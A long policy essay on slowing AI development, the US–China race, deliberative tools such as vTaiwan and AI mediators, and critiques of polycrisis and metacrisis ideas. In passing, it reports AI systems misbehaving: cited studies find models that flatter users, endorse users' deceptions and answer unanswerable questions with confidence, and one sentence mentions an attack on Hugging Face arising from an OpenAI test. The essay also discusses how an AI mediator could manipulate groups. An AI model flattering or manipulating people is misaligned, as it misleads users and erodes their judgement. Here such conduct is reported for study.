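Suppose a company produces a new model every *T* days and needs each one to build the next. A wait of *w* days would cut the number of models it produces per year to T/(T + w) of what it was. If *T* is 180, a 14-day wait means 7% fewer models, a 60-day wait 25% fewer, and a 90-day wait a third fewer. These are upper limits, because staff can keep working with the older model while they wait. Anthropic's rule is therefore mild, and even the proposed law would slow progress rather than stop it.

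Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want much more, and have a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for people to control. Its aim is clearer than Amodei's, but somebody would still have to say in advance which systems are uncontrollable.

### The case against slowing down

President Donald Trump rejected the idea the day after Amodei's first essay. According to *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026), he argued that America leads China and must stay ahead because "whoever wins AI wins", and that winning would itself help with the risks. He said that "negative forces", which he did not name, were warning of things that won't happen. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, also considers the risks overblown.

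Others doubt the motives of the people asking for a slowdown. The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* quotes David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI, as suspecting "regulatory capture", in which established companies get rules that hold back newer rivals. Trump called the campaign a hoax and asked when the leaders of an industry had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. The two complaints conflict, because the same rules can't both protect the leading companies and ruin them. Sacks's is more plausible, and Anthropic went public in the same autumn. The risk of regulatory capture is a good reason to let someone other than the companies write the rules.

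Sacks also told the companies that if their unreleased models frightened them, they could slow down without anyone's permission. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) gives the usual reply, that competition prevents any company from slowing down alone. The pauses of 2026 partly support both claims. Companies did stop on their own for weeks, but none has stopped long enough to lose its competitive position.

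The most serious objection to slowing down is that China would catch up. If America were seven months ahead and halved its speed while China kept its pace, the lead would be gone in 14 months. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* disputes that China would keep its pace. Chinese companies train their models on the output of American ones and copy methods that others have already paid to test. ChinaTalk estimates that China is 6 to 7 months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind without this help. With less American work to copy, China would slow down too. Limits on computing power would shrink America's lead but probably not eliminate it, and delaying releases might not shrink it at all.

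The last conclusion depends on security. Holding a model back deprives China of it only if China can't steal it first. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin thinks it entirely possible that Chinese spies are already taking American models. If so, a delay would keep the models from the public but not from China, so developers should probably improve security before delaying releases for longer.

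Amodei's plan also has conflicting effects. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* notes that he wants tighter controls on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. These would protect America's lead, which makes it easier for Washington to slow down, but they also give Beijing a reason to refuse a joint agreement, so a treaty would have to offer China something better than second place. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, described the call for pacing as an attempt to preserve Washington's "monopolistic hegemony".

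Wiblin cites figures in which 67% of Americans think AI is advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly, so public opinion is not the obstacle to a pacing law in America. Overriding a president's veto of such a law would take 67 senators and 290 representatives. The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, with 56 senators and at least 250 representatives, so even if they all voted to override, they would need 11 Republican senators and as many as 40 Republican representatives to join them. Wiblin expects that popular measures, such as stronger protection against theft, could pass sooner.

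Elon Musk endorsed Amodei's call but doubted that research would slow. He suggested that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public instead, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding them would help against criminals who misuse AI products, but it would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which came from a test inside OpenAI.

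### Protection before danger

Slowing everything equally can make matters worse. If AI becomes able to break into most software in 2027 and engineers finish tools to repair that software in 2029, the world is exposed for two years. If AI development and the repair work both slow to half speed in 2027, the exposure lasts four years. A slowdown that begins after the danger arrives helps only if it doesn't slow the protective work.

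Bostrom's principle of *differential technological development* is to delay dangerous technologies and speed up the ones that protect people from them, so that the protection arrives first.

Biologists once paused some of their research and used the time to make it safer. In July 1974 a group led by Paul Berg asked colleagues everywhere to suspend some experiments that combined the DNA of different organisms. The pause held, and the following February, at Asilomar in California, scientists agreed to resume most of the work under precautions that matched the risk. One precaution was a new technology, bacteria so weakened that they could hardly survive outside a laboratory. American guidelines followed in 1976.

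But those biologists mostly depended on public grants, so a few agencies could insist on the rules, and there was no industry yet to object. The experiments also turned out to be less dangerous than people had feared. AI companies, by contrast, have investors, customers and rivals. It is also harder to tell which AI research is protective. A program that finds security flaws for owners to repair can also find them for attackers, who need only one flaw that the owners have missed.

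### Better schools for a different century

Jonathan Rowson and Zak Stein would start with education, because both trace the metacrisis to how people think and what they learn to value. In the essay "Bildung in the 21st Century" (2019), Rowson argues for *Bildung*, a German ideal of education as the lifelong development of the whole person and citizen. Stein, in *Education in a Time Between Worlds* (2019), wants to replace standardised schooling with local centres where people of all ages learn from one another.

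Their supporters point to Scandinavia. The first Danish folk high school opened in 1844, for young adults from farming families, and the movement later spread to neighbouring countries. The schools taught history, song and discussion as well as practical subjects. Tomas Björkman, who founded Perspectiva with Rowson, and Lene Rachel Andersen argue in *The Nordic Secret* (2017) that such schools helped turn poor, undemocratic countries into rich, stable democracies. It's possible, but those countries also had widespread literacy, land reform and good markets for their butter and timber, and nobody can separate the effect of the schools from the effects of these other factors.

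A much smaller intervention has better evidence behind it. "Training for Wisdom" (Grossmann and colleagues, 2021) reports two preregistered experiments with 555 Canadian and American adults. Some kept a diary for a month about the most important event of each day, writing about themselves in the third person ("she" rather than "I"). Afterward, they reasoned more wisely about conflicts in their own lives than before, with more humility and more attention to other viewpoints. People who wrote in the first person did not improve in the same way. A week-long version gave a similar result.

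People can learn to reason more wisely about quarrels, at least for a while, but it is unclear whether widespread diary-keeping would lead a country to elect a wiser government. The main difficulty is time. A child who starts school at six in 2027 will be eighteen in 2039, whereas Amodei worries about the next year or two. Education may be the right long-term approach, but it is too slow to address this decade's AI.

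### What Taiwan's deliberation changed

Institutions can change faster than generations do. In March 2014 students occupied Taiwan's parliament for about three weeks to protest against a trade agreement with China. Afterwards, volunteer programmers and the government set up vTaiwan, a process for discussing new laws online. Schmachtenberger cites Taiwan's experiments as one of the few existing practices that point towards a third attractor.

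The process uses software called Polis. Participants write short statements, and others agree, disagree or pass. Nobody can reply, which removes most of the reward for being rude. The software sorts people into groups with similar votes, then looks for statements that every group supports. Leaving out a small correction for groups with few votes, it multiplies the rates of agreement across groups. Here is how that would work for two invented statements about taxis, with 700 people in group A and 300 in group B:

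| Statement | Agreement in A | Agreement in B | Agreement overall | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban taxi apps | 95% | 10% | 69.5% | 0.095 |
| Require passenger insurance | 65% | 65% | 65% | 0.42 |

A simple majority vote would rank the ban higher. Polis ranks insurance higher, because a statement can't do well if one group hates it.

In 2015 vTaiwan took up the dispute between taxi drivers and Uber. Participants began in opposed camps but came to agree on points such as insurance and proper licences. The government used these points when it changed the law in 2016, on a subject where other governments were stuck. The new rules let taxis work through apps. Uber stopped its service early in 2017 after heavy fines, then returned two months later with licensed partners.

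By 2018 vTaiwan had dealt with 26 issues, and more than 80% had led to some government action, Chris Horton reported in MIT Technology Review that year. That could mean anything from a new law to a smaller administrative step, and most of the issues concerned digital business. Jason Hsu, a legislator who had helped to set up the process, complained that the government was free to ignore it. Use of vTaiwan later declined. The government's petition site, Join, has a stronger rule, under which any petition with 5,000 signatures gets an official answer. In 2017 a complaint there that the tax software was terrible led officials to redesign it with the people who had complained.

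The most relevant case is from 2024. In March, when fraudsters were using fake videos of celebrities in advertisements, Taiwan's digital ministry sent text messages to 200,000 random numbers and brought 447 people together online to discuss what to do. About four months later, in July, the legislature passed an anti-fraud law that makes large platforms verify advertisers and binds foreign companies that advertise in Taiwan. Public anger about fraud was already strong, so the law might have passed anyway.

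In each of these successes, the government that listened also had the power to act. Deliberation in Taipei can't settle how fast a company in San Francisco trains its next model, or whether China follows. Taiwan's example shows how a society can find out what it wants and do it reasonably quickly, but not how to deal with competition between societies, which is what Schmachtenberger blames most.

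### An AI mediator

If skilled mediators and time are in short supply, AI might provide both. The best-known test comes from Google DeepMind. "AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation" (Tessler et al., 2024) describes the "Habermas Machine", named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas.

Each person in a small group first writes an opinion on a political question, such as whether to lower the voting age. A language model drafts several statements for the group as a whole. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and a simulated election picks the winner. Members write criticisms of the winning statement, and the system produces a revised version.

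The research involved 5,734 people. Participants preferred the AI's statement to the human mediator's 56% of the time, and rated the AI's statements as clearer, more informative and less biased. Agreement within groups was about eight percentage points higher after the process. A virtual citizens' assembly with a representative British sample gave similar results.

A 56% preference is a narrow win, and the human mediators were ordinary participants rather than professionals. The system's advantage is that it could serve thousands of groups at once. It produces agreement, but a group can agree on something false, and the system did not check facts. Nobody had to live with the decision, either.

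Later work moved out of the laboratory. Early in 2025, nearly 8,000 residents of the county around Bowling Green, Kentucky, used Polis to say what they wanted for the area over the next 25 years, and AI tools from Google sorted and summarised about 4,000 ideas. More than 80% of voters agreed with over half of the ideas. This shows that the method can reach many people, but agreeing was easy because nobody had to choose between ideas, for example between a park and a clinic.

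People may not want an AI mediator. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in "Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation", asked 1,850 Germans about taking part in public discussions. Respondents were less willing to join a discussion if AI ran it, and expected it to be worse. If people who distrust AI don't take part, the common ground that the AI finds will not reflect their views.

### Wise machines

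"Imagining and Building Wise Machines" (Johnson and colleagues, 2024) aims for AI that reasons wisely, which is more ambitious than a mediator that takes people's opinions roughly as they are. The team, which included the wisdom researcher Igor Grossmann and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, argues that AI is already good at solving well-defined problems but poor at metacognition. A wise adviser uses metacognition to notice when a question has no clear answer, when it knows too little, or when a method that usually works doesn't fit.

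They expect a system that recognizes its limits to fail less often in unfamiliar situations, and to explain itself and cooperate better. They also think it may be safer than one that follows a fixed list of values, since people disagree about what belongs on the list. To measure progress, they suggest borrowing tests of wise reasoning from psychology and scoring the AI's reasoning as well as its answers.

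Tests since then mostly confirm the diagnosis. Griot and colleagues (2025) gave twelve language models medical exam questions, some altered so that no option was right or the question had no answer. Most models confidently picked an option anyway. Cheng and colleagues (2025), in "Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence", found that eleven models approved of what users had done 50% more often than people did, even when users described deceiving someone. In two experiments with 1,604 people, those who discussed a conflict with a flattering AI became more convinced they were right and less willing to make peace. They also trusted that AI more and were more willing to use it again.

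These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. But in METR's tests of November 2026, models judged philosophical arguments worse than people did, which suggests that the weakness remains. Cheng's finding is more worrying because it concerns what customers want as well as what models can do. The diary-keepers in Grossmann's experiment learned to doubt their own side of a quarrel, but if customers prefer an adviser that takes their side, a company that sells a wiser one may lose them, and competition will favour flattery.

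### Who runs the adviser

An AI mediator has to know what each person would accept, and the same knowledge could be used to manipulate them. In persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, false claims persuaded people about as well as true ones. A mediator that drafts a group's statement could lean slightly the same way every time without any single group noticing. Researchers could test for this bias by giving the system thousands of invented groups with mirror-image opinions and checking whether its drafts favour one side.

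Dependence is harder to test for, but there is an example from medicine. A 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues followed experienced specialists in Poland who began using AI to spot growths in the bowel. In examinations done without AI, they found at least one precancerous growth 28% of the time before it was introduced and 22% of the time afterwards. The study was not a randomised trial, so something else may have caused the decline. Still, these were experts at a task with a clear right answer, so the decline could be measured. Citizens who leave compromise to a machine might lose the skill without noticing, because they would have no similar measure of it.

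Capture is the risk that most resembles Schmachtenberger's second attractor. The organisations best able to build an AI adviser are the companies and governments whose conduct people most need to discuss. Suppose a town is deciding whether to tax data centres, and the AI mediator belongs to a company that owns one. The town could publish all the opinions that went in, have systems from two competing companies each draft a statement, and let residents vote on the result. These steps would catch a bias that only one company had, but both companies would probably want the same answer on a data-centre tax.

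## Are these ideas too vague to guide decisions?

Slowing AI down, protecting hospitals and improving democracy all cost money, and someone has to decide how much each gets. An account of why the world is in trouble should help with that decision. Critics say that polycrisis and metacrisis are too vague to help, but "vague" covers at least five separate complaints, and a good answer to one may not answer another.

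The complaints also carry less weight against a *frame*, which only has to make people notice something they would otherwise miss, than against a *theory that ranks options*. A doctor who remembers to treat the whole patient is using a frame. It leads her to ask a man with chest pain about his job and his drinking, but it doesn't help her decide whether to see him before a woman with a broken leg. For that she needs a theory that ranks options, such as a triage score, and the hospital can count how often the score is wrong.

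Some of the sharpest criticism comes from effective altruists, who try to work out where money and effort do the most good. In January 2023, someone asked them in an online discussion why they paid so little attention to Daniel Schmachtenberger and the metacrisis. Most who answered used pseudonyms.

### What would count against them?

The political scientist Daniel Drezner (2023), in *Are we headed toward a "polycrisis"?*, comes close to calling the theory unfalsifiable. He points out that polycrisis writers call the world's systems too complex to predict, yet expect a crisis in one system to worsen the others. He gives two cases from 2022 in which one crisis eased another. China's long lockdowns reduced its demand for goods while prices were rising elsewhere, which helped to contain inflation. Europe's unusually mild autumn and winter, probably connected with climate change, reduced its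 need for energy just when Russia was cutting off supplies.

The charge of inconsistency is weaker than the examples. Nobody can predict where a drunk driver will crash, but drink still makes a crash more likely. Similarly, crises might usually worsen each other even if nobody can foresee how. That is a claim about frequency, so evidence can contradict it. Søgaard Jørgensen's finding that harmful patterns of behaviour seldom dampen one another would look doubtful if a second team independently scored the same pairs of patterns very differently. Michael Lawrence of the Cascade Institute, who has led much of the work on defining polycrisis, conceded in 2024 that his group's published diagrams showed only amplifying loops and that dampening ones should come next.

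This reply works only for a narrow definition of polycrisis. In one sense that Aeon describes, the only polycrisis is the present epoch, and no evidence could show that an epoch hadn't happened. Researchers also disagree about when a crisis begins. Lawrence's group counts a crisis only once harm has occurred, so it excludes the Cuban Missile Crisis. Another group includes it because they count any period of high and rising risk. A tense but peaceful decade could therefore be a polycrisis under one group's definition and not under the other's.

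Metacrisis theorists have more trouble with this objection. In *Polycrisis, Metacrisis, Systemic Risk*, Matt Boyd writes that if policy suppresses one expression of humanity's appetites, the underlying drive tends to resurface through another. If deforestation falls and plastic waste rises, Boyd can say the drive has moved, and if both rise, he can say nobody has dealt with it. Only a fall in every kind of harm would count against his claim, and some kind of harm is always rising. He could fix this by naming in advance which harm should grow after a particular reform, and by when.

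In *Metacrisis as a framework for AI governance*, Jonah Wilberg also claims that a civilisation typically rewards beliefs that justify it, and that this dampens efforts to change it. He is probably right, but a careless defender of the theory could use the point to dismiss any critic as a product of the system. The statistical test for a single common cause would be a better defence, since the theory could fail it.

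### Where to start when everything is connected

Knowing that problems are connected doesn't make it obvious which to tackle first. The columnist Andreas Kluth would rather go back to dealing with crises one at a time. A participant in the 2023 discussion accepted that the world's dangers make each other worse but intended to keep working on AI, believing it would probably become dangerous sooner than the rest. Ranking problems by how soon they will become dangerous is a good method, and it doesn't require the concept of polycrisis or metacrisis.

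The Cascade Institute tries to make the idea of polycrisis more concrete by mapping it. In *Introduction to Polycrisis Analysis*, Lawrence, Shipman and Homer-Dixon (2024) tell analysts to choose the most important stresses, triggers and crises, draw arrows from cause to effect, and find the elements with the most arrows leading out of them. These "influential" elements may be good places to intervene. Lawrence and colleagues advise using no more than 12 elements per diagram, because viewers get lost in larger ones.

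Counting arrows is a crude way to set priorities. If debt has four arrows that each add 1 unit of harm, and dependence on imported grain has one arrow that adds 10, counting ranks debt first even though it adds less harm. Counting also ignores cost. An analyst can change the result by splitting one effect into three, and the result depends heavily on which 12 elements are included. Lawrence and colleagues allow analysts to use intuition as well as data, so two honest teams could produce quite different maps.

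A more useful part of their method is to ask, when several arrows lead to the same crisis, whether each cause is enough by itself or all of them have to be present. A hospital loses power only if the grid *and* its generator fail, so fixing either one prevents the blackout, and the hospital should buy the cheaper fix. But it may have to turn patients away if the power fails, *or* its staff fall ill, *or* criminals lock its records. If all three are likely to happen together, fixing one of them achieves almost nothing. Safety engineers have used the same logic since the 1960s in diagrams called fault trees, but people who plan for pandemics seldom draw one with people who plan for cyberattacks.

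Metacrisis theorists don't need a map to set priorities, because their theory already puts the common cause first. But the deepest cause isn't always the best place to intervene. Bad driving causes most car crashes, but seat belts save lives without making anyone a better driver. The theorists would first have to agree on the cause, and a funder would then need to know how much harm it does, how much it would cost to change, and how likely the attempt is to work.

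### A problem with a tested solution

A participant in the 2023 discussion, writing as DirectedEvolution, wanted "clear problem-solution pairs with good evidence", a straightforward mechanism and enough feedback to see whether the solution was working. His example was approval voting, in which people vote for as many candidates as they like and the one with the most votes wins. He was less excited by questions such as what money really is.

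Another participant had studied Game B, a movement close to Schmachtenberger's thinking that hopes to build a society without collective action problems. He was 90% confident that the movement was unnecessarily vague and 85% confident that it lacked tangible feedback. A supporter of the metacrisis idea more or less confirmed this when he admitted that he didn't know how to measure the success of a campaign he was working on for truthful media.

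The best reply came from a participant called Stavros, who argued that solutions that look effective in isolation can be useless in context, because people who escape one danger are then killed by another. DirectedEvolution's own example gives him some support. Voters in Fargo, North Dakota, adopted approval voting in 2018. The solution was clear and had a simple mechanism, but the state legislature banned it in 2025. Boyd's version of the metacrisis describes this kind of loss.

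Stavros has only shown that small solutions can fail, and large ones can too. He proposed finding a way to "scale" trust, which he considered the bottleneck in almost every other problem, but he didn't explain how to do it. The first person to answer the original question had already noticed that reforming institutions requires institutions that work, when the complaint is that they don't. He preferred to find the groups and agencies that still function and help them grow.

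Wilberg goes further than most towards saying what a metacrisis view would change in practice. He thinks three kinds of work on AI governance deserve more attention:

- *Connected risks.* Researchers would study how far AI amplifies environmental damage, bad information and conflict between great powers, how far these amplify the dangers of AI, and which global systems could become less vulnerable to it.
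- *Economic and political institutions.* People working on AI safety would treat bringing these institutions into line with human values as part of the job, including through major interventions in markets.
- *Coordination without tyranny.* Funders would support AI advisers for governments and citizens, AI that helps people cooperate, and research into how a small group might use AI to seize power.

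His reasoning on the last of these is the most specific. He thinks work on AI governance mostly aims to prevent chaos caused by failed coordination, and that giving equal attention to the danger of authoritarian control would shift money and staff toward it. A foundation could act on that immediately, for instance by checking what share of its grants goes to each danger.

But much of the work on Wilberg's list already has supporters who came to it without metacrisis theory. The research group Forethought studies AI-enabled coups, and the Cooperative AI Foundation supports AI that helps people cooperate. Wilberg acknowledges that metacrisis theory tends not to explore government or company policy in detail, and he includes the validity of the whole framing among the questions to investigate. "Major interventions in markets" could mean a tax on computing power or public ownership of the AI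 companies, and the theory doesn't help anyone choose between them.

Polycrisis does somewhat better on this objection, because a particular link between crises can have a particular remedy. If export bans turn a bad harvest abroad into hunger at home, a government can store grain, and researchers can check whether countries with larger stores had smaller price rises in 2022. The literature as a whole has made little use of this advantage, since few of the works that Rakowski and colleagues reviewed discuss who might carry out a remedy. *A systemic risk assessment methodological framework for the global polycrisis* (2025) at least builds its method on two recent food and energy crises. That is a reasonable start, although a method that explains those crises may still miss the next one.

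### New names for old problems

DirectedEvolution also thought that "metacrisis" bundled together ideas that people already discussed under other names, such as Moloch. A similar complaint about "polycrisis" is that it renames systemic risk. Lawrence and colleagues see two differences between them besides the one between possible and actual harm. Research on systemic risk usually looks at one or two systems, while a polycrisis involves several. That research also stresses how complex the risks are, while Lawrence and colleagues stress the complexity of the systems that produce them.

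The last of these is hard to turn into different advice for anyone. The other two are real differences, but of timing and scope. Drezner describes how, when Lehman Brothers went bankrupt, few observers realised that the oldest American money market fund had lent to it. The fund's shares fell below a dollar, which people had considered unthinkable, and credit seized up. An expert on systemic risk can explain all this with existing tools, because it happened within finance. "Polycrisis" adds the advice to keep following the chain of effects into food, health and politics. That advice is useful, and a new word may be worth having if it gets a bank regulator and an epidemiologist to talk to each other.

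The charge of renaming existing ideas applies more strongly to Schmachtenberger's metacrisis. Wilberg himself points out that Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, Allan Dafoe's 2018 research agenda and Dan Hendrycks's textbook on AI safety all discuss races or failures to coordinate. Jonathan Rowson and Zak Stein can more fairly say that they are not renaming anything, since the causes they describe, delusion and failed education, differ from a prisoner's dilemma. However, those causes are much harder to measure than an incentive.

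### Helplessness

Drezner worries that diagrams of everything going wrong at once make it look as though nobody can do anything. He applies the economist Albert Hirschman's "futility thesis", an argument people use against reform, to the belief that it is already too late for action to help. A reply to Drezner on the website Resilience rejects his dismissal of the polycrisis but shares his concern about fatalism.

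Some polycrisis research invites this complaint. One group of researchers describes the present as a "now-permanent state of polycrisis" and says that policymakers can influence only how hard the landing will be. Lawrence is more careful, and grants that talk of systems can hide the people who act within them and create an unjustified sense that the outcome is fixed. He also cites a database, compiled by Daniel Hoyer and colleagues, of about 150 past episodes in which societies faced several crises at once. The outcomes ranged from collapse to successful reform, so these cases are no reason to treat disaster as inevitable.

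Lawrence and colleagues also describe two strategies. The first is to strengthen whatever keeps a system stable when it is working well. The second, for a system that is stable but harmful, is to weaken what holds it in place and prepare a better alternative before the next shock arrives. The second strategy is far from fatalistic because it treats a crisis as an opportunity, although they warn that the system may settle into a worse state.

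Politicians can also use these terms to avoid responsibility. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, reports that sceptics don't want policymakers to explain problems away as a baffling polycrisis without making a real effort to find new solutions. But narrow explanations can be excuses too. During Canada's record wildfires in 2023, several politicians blamed lightning and careless campers and refused to discuss the warming and drought that made the fires so destructive. Lawrence and colleagues call this "trigger fixation".

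Hoyer's evidence counters fatalism about polycrisis much better than fatalism about the metacrisis. A society can survive several crises with its competitive incentives and evolved appetites unchanged, so its survival doesn't show that anyone can remove a deeper cause. Boyd finds his account "liberating rather than deflating" because it connects climate work with other efforts to reduce risk, but readers who learn that the cause is human evolution may feel otherwise. Whether either word makes people give up is an open question.

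### Ten million dollars for AI risk

Suppose a foundation has $10 million to spend on reducing the risks of AI. It can pay for independent evaluations of AI models, for backup power and emergency planning in hospitals and electricity grids, or for deliberative institutions such as citizens' assemblies. The numbers below are invented, and the benefits include a money value for lives saved.

A single-risk analyst begins with one threat model, such as an AI-driven attack that causes a large blackout. Suppose the attack has a 10% chance of happening in the next ten years and would do $20 billion of damage. Evaluations might cut that chance to 9.9% by leading companies to fix dangerous models before release, which would be worth $20 million (0.1% × $20 billion). Spending on resilience would leave the chance unchanged but reduce the damage by 0.5%, which is worth $10 million (10% × 0.5% × $20 billion),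 so the analyst chooses evaluations.

A polycrisis analyst asks what else might be going wrong during an AI attack. In 2017 Hurricane Irma damaged Puerto Rico's power grid, and the authorities sent emergency supplies from there to islands that Irma had hit harder. Two weeks later Hurricane Maria struck Puerto Rico, and thousands died. If one AI attack in five came during another crisis, such as a heatwave or an epidemic, and did $60 billion of damage instead of $20 billion, the average damage per attack would rise to $28 billion.

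This doesn't change the choice, because both options become 40% more valuable: preventing a worse attack is worth more, and so is withstanding one. Entanglement changes the ranking only if one of the options affects the link between the crises. For example, if resilience spending buys backup power that keeps a hospital's cooling and ventilators running in a heatwave, it might prevent 2% of the damage in those cases instead of 0.5%. Resilience would then be worth $32 million, while evaluations would still be worth $28 million.

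Resilience also reduces the damage from blackouts unrelated to AI. If storms and ordinary breakdowns create a 40% chance of another $20 billion blackout over the ten years, reducing that damage by 0.5% is worth a further $40 million.

| What the analyst counts | Evaluations | Resilience |
|---|---|---|
| An AI attack by itself | $20m | $10m |
| Also, that some attacks come during another crisis | $28m | $14m |
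| Also, that backup power helps most in those cases | $28m | $32m |
| Also, blackouts that AI didn't cause | $28m | $72m |

Ordinary cost-benefit reasoning can handle every row. An economist who knew the facts would count the coinciding crises and the storms without having heard of a polycrisis. In practice, though, the foundation's AI team may never ask about heatwaves, and its charter may stop it from counting benefits unrelated to AI. The polycrisis frame corrects an omission in the cost-benefit analysis but doesn't replace the method. The analyst still needs the same hard-to-get facts: how often crises coincide, how much worse that makes them, and what effect the money would have.

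The analyst should also check whether the remedy creates a new weakness. Israel built desalination plants to relieve its water shortages and now depends on them heavily, so an attack or breakdown could cut off much of its water. A hospital that installs an internet-connected power system might give an AI attacker another way in.

A metacrisis analyst would probably favour deliberation, since better collective decisions might reduce all the risks together. If those risks carry an expected cost of $1 trillion over the ten years, spending the $10 million on deliberation only has to reduce that cost by about one part in 14,000 to beat the $72 million from resilience. No study could detect so small an effect, or even establish whether it was positive. Analysts would also have a reason to exaggerate, because the more harms they attribute to the common cause, the smaller the improvement needed to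 justify the grant.

France's citizens' convention on climate offers some evidence of what the money might buy. It met in 2019 and 2020, had 150 members chosen by lot and cost more than €5 million, so the foundation could afford one or two like it. President Emmanuel Macron had promised to pass on the members' proposals "without filter", but he rejected three immediately, and his government weakened or dropped many others. The metacrisis analyst would therefore need to know whether a similar convention's proposals would bind anyone with power over AI.

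The choice also depends on which metacrisis theorist the foundation consults. Stein would want to spend the money on education, which isn't one of the options. Someone who follows Schmachtenberger and blames competition might prefer evaluations after all, because rivals are more likely to keep agreements when they can check on each other. They would also want evaluators to keep each model's capabilities confidential, for the reason the race model gives. Here the theory affects how the foundation spends its money, but game theory would have given the same advice.

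| View | Likely choice | Facts it still needs | Different from full cost-benefit reasoning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single risk | Evaluations | Chance of an attack, damage, effect of testing | Yes, if it leaves out other benefits |
| Polycrisis | Resilience | How often crises coincide, and which links the money would weaken | No, but it finds benefits that specialists may miss |
| Metacrisis | Deliberation, or evaluations that help rivals trust each other | What the common cause is, and how much $10 million would change it | Only if the foundation accepts a common cause without an estimate of its effect |

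The ordinary questions of who already funds the work and whether the funder should be independent could matter more than any of this. Governments and utilities already spend billions on electricity grids, so another $10 million may achieve little unless it pays for something they neglect, such as joint emergency exercises. AI companies can easily afford evaluations, but a company that pays its own evaluator has some influence over the result, which is a good reason for a foundation to pay instead.

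### Forecasts that events can check

Lawrence and colleagues admit that no analysis of stresses has yet predicted precisely when or where a system would tip into crisis, and that this makes such analysis less useful for short-term decisions. They still think stresses are a better guide than lists of risks, which tend to change with the news. Only four of the top ten risks on the World Economic Forum's 2023 list were still in the top ten a year later.

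Their April 2024 guide includes a diagram that readers can check against later events. In the diagram, economic turmoil creates grievances that help nationalist leaders win power. Those leaders cut economic ties with other countries and withdraw from international cooperation, which weakens action on climate change and makes the turmoil worse. In November 2024, Donald Trump won an election in which many voters were angry about prices. In 2025 he ordered America's withdrawal from the Paris climate agreement and imposed high tariffs on most of its trading partners.

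This fits the diagram well, but Trump had already left the Paris agreement and raised tariffs in his first term, so the pattern wasn't hard to guess. Turmoil can also remove nationalists from power, and the diagram has no arrow for this. Poland's Law and Justice party lost its majority in October 2023, after inflation had peaked at more than 18% that February. The diagram's creators called the loop "certainly not inevitable" and gave no probability, so neither country's election could have proved them wrong.

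Sceptics have misjudged trends too. In January 2023 Drezner offered the recent decline of populism as a sign that the world was recovering, but the decline didn't last. He had better evidence in the shortages of computer chips and container ships, which had already turned into gluts. He also says researchers have found little support for Thomas Homer-Dixon's older argument that scarce resources would lead to more international violence. That may be slightly unfair, because in his best-known work Homer-Dixon expected scarcity to cause violence mostly within countries rather than between them.

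Supporters of the metacrisis idea have made bolder forecasts. Stavros called it a "powerfully predictive" model and put the chance of an irreversible loss of civilisation's capacities at 50% within 30 years and 95% within 100. These numbers are clear, but nobody can check the first until 2053, and he didn't explain how he derived them from the theory. A shorter-term forecast would be more useful, for example that a given number of countries will repeal their AI safety laws by 2030.

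### From vocabulary to decisions

International officials have often used the word "polycrisis" since 2022. Lawrence and colleagues' 2025 report on global stresses appeared under licence to the Global Risk Institute in Financial Services, which shows that the financial industry is interested in the concept. Showing that the concept has changed a decision would require evidence such as a bank holding more capital because of it.

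The United Nations offers a better example of the reasoning, though not of the word's influence. In March 2022, less than three weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, Secretary-General António Guterres set up a crisis group to deal with food, energy and finance together. That July, the UN and Turkey brokered a deal to let Ukrainian grain leave through the Black Sea, and the UN signed a parallel agreement with Russia to help Russian food and fertiliser reach world markets. Including fertiliser made sense only to people who had worked out how war and energy prices would affect the next harvest. Ukraine exported almost 33 million tonnes of food under the deal before Russia withdrew a year later. The officials who designed the deal were thinking about entangled crises, but they acted months before Adam Tooze's column made "polycrisis" fashionable.

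The decisions easiest to trace to the idea of a metacrisis are decisions to study it, such as the founding of the Civilization Research Institute. Taiwan's experiments with deliberation don't count as an application of the idea, because Schmachtenberger cites them as existing practices that fit his theory. A fairer test would be for a foundation to use Wilberg's list to move money from one programme to another, then report what the programme that received the money achieved.

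Supporters of the two concepts also make different claims for them. The Cascade Institute (2024) says that polycrisis is a valuable tool for "generating actionable insights". It does so when an analyst finds a link that money or law can weaken, as the UN did with fertiliser, but a diagram that doesn't show how strong the links are can't be used to rank the options. Wilberg claims only that metacrisis theory can organise thinking about AI governance and suggest research priorities, and his point about authoritarian control is a fair example of such a priority. Stavros and Boyd make the much stronger claim that work on separate problems will keep falling short until people deal with the underlying causes. A funder who took that literally would stop paying for hospital generators, and should ask for far better evidence first.
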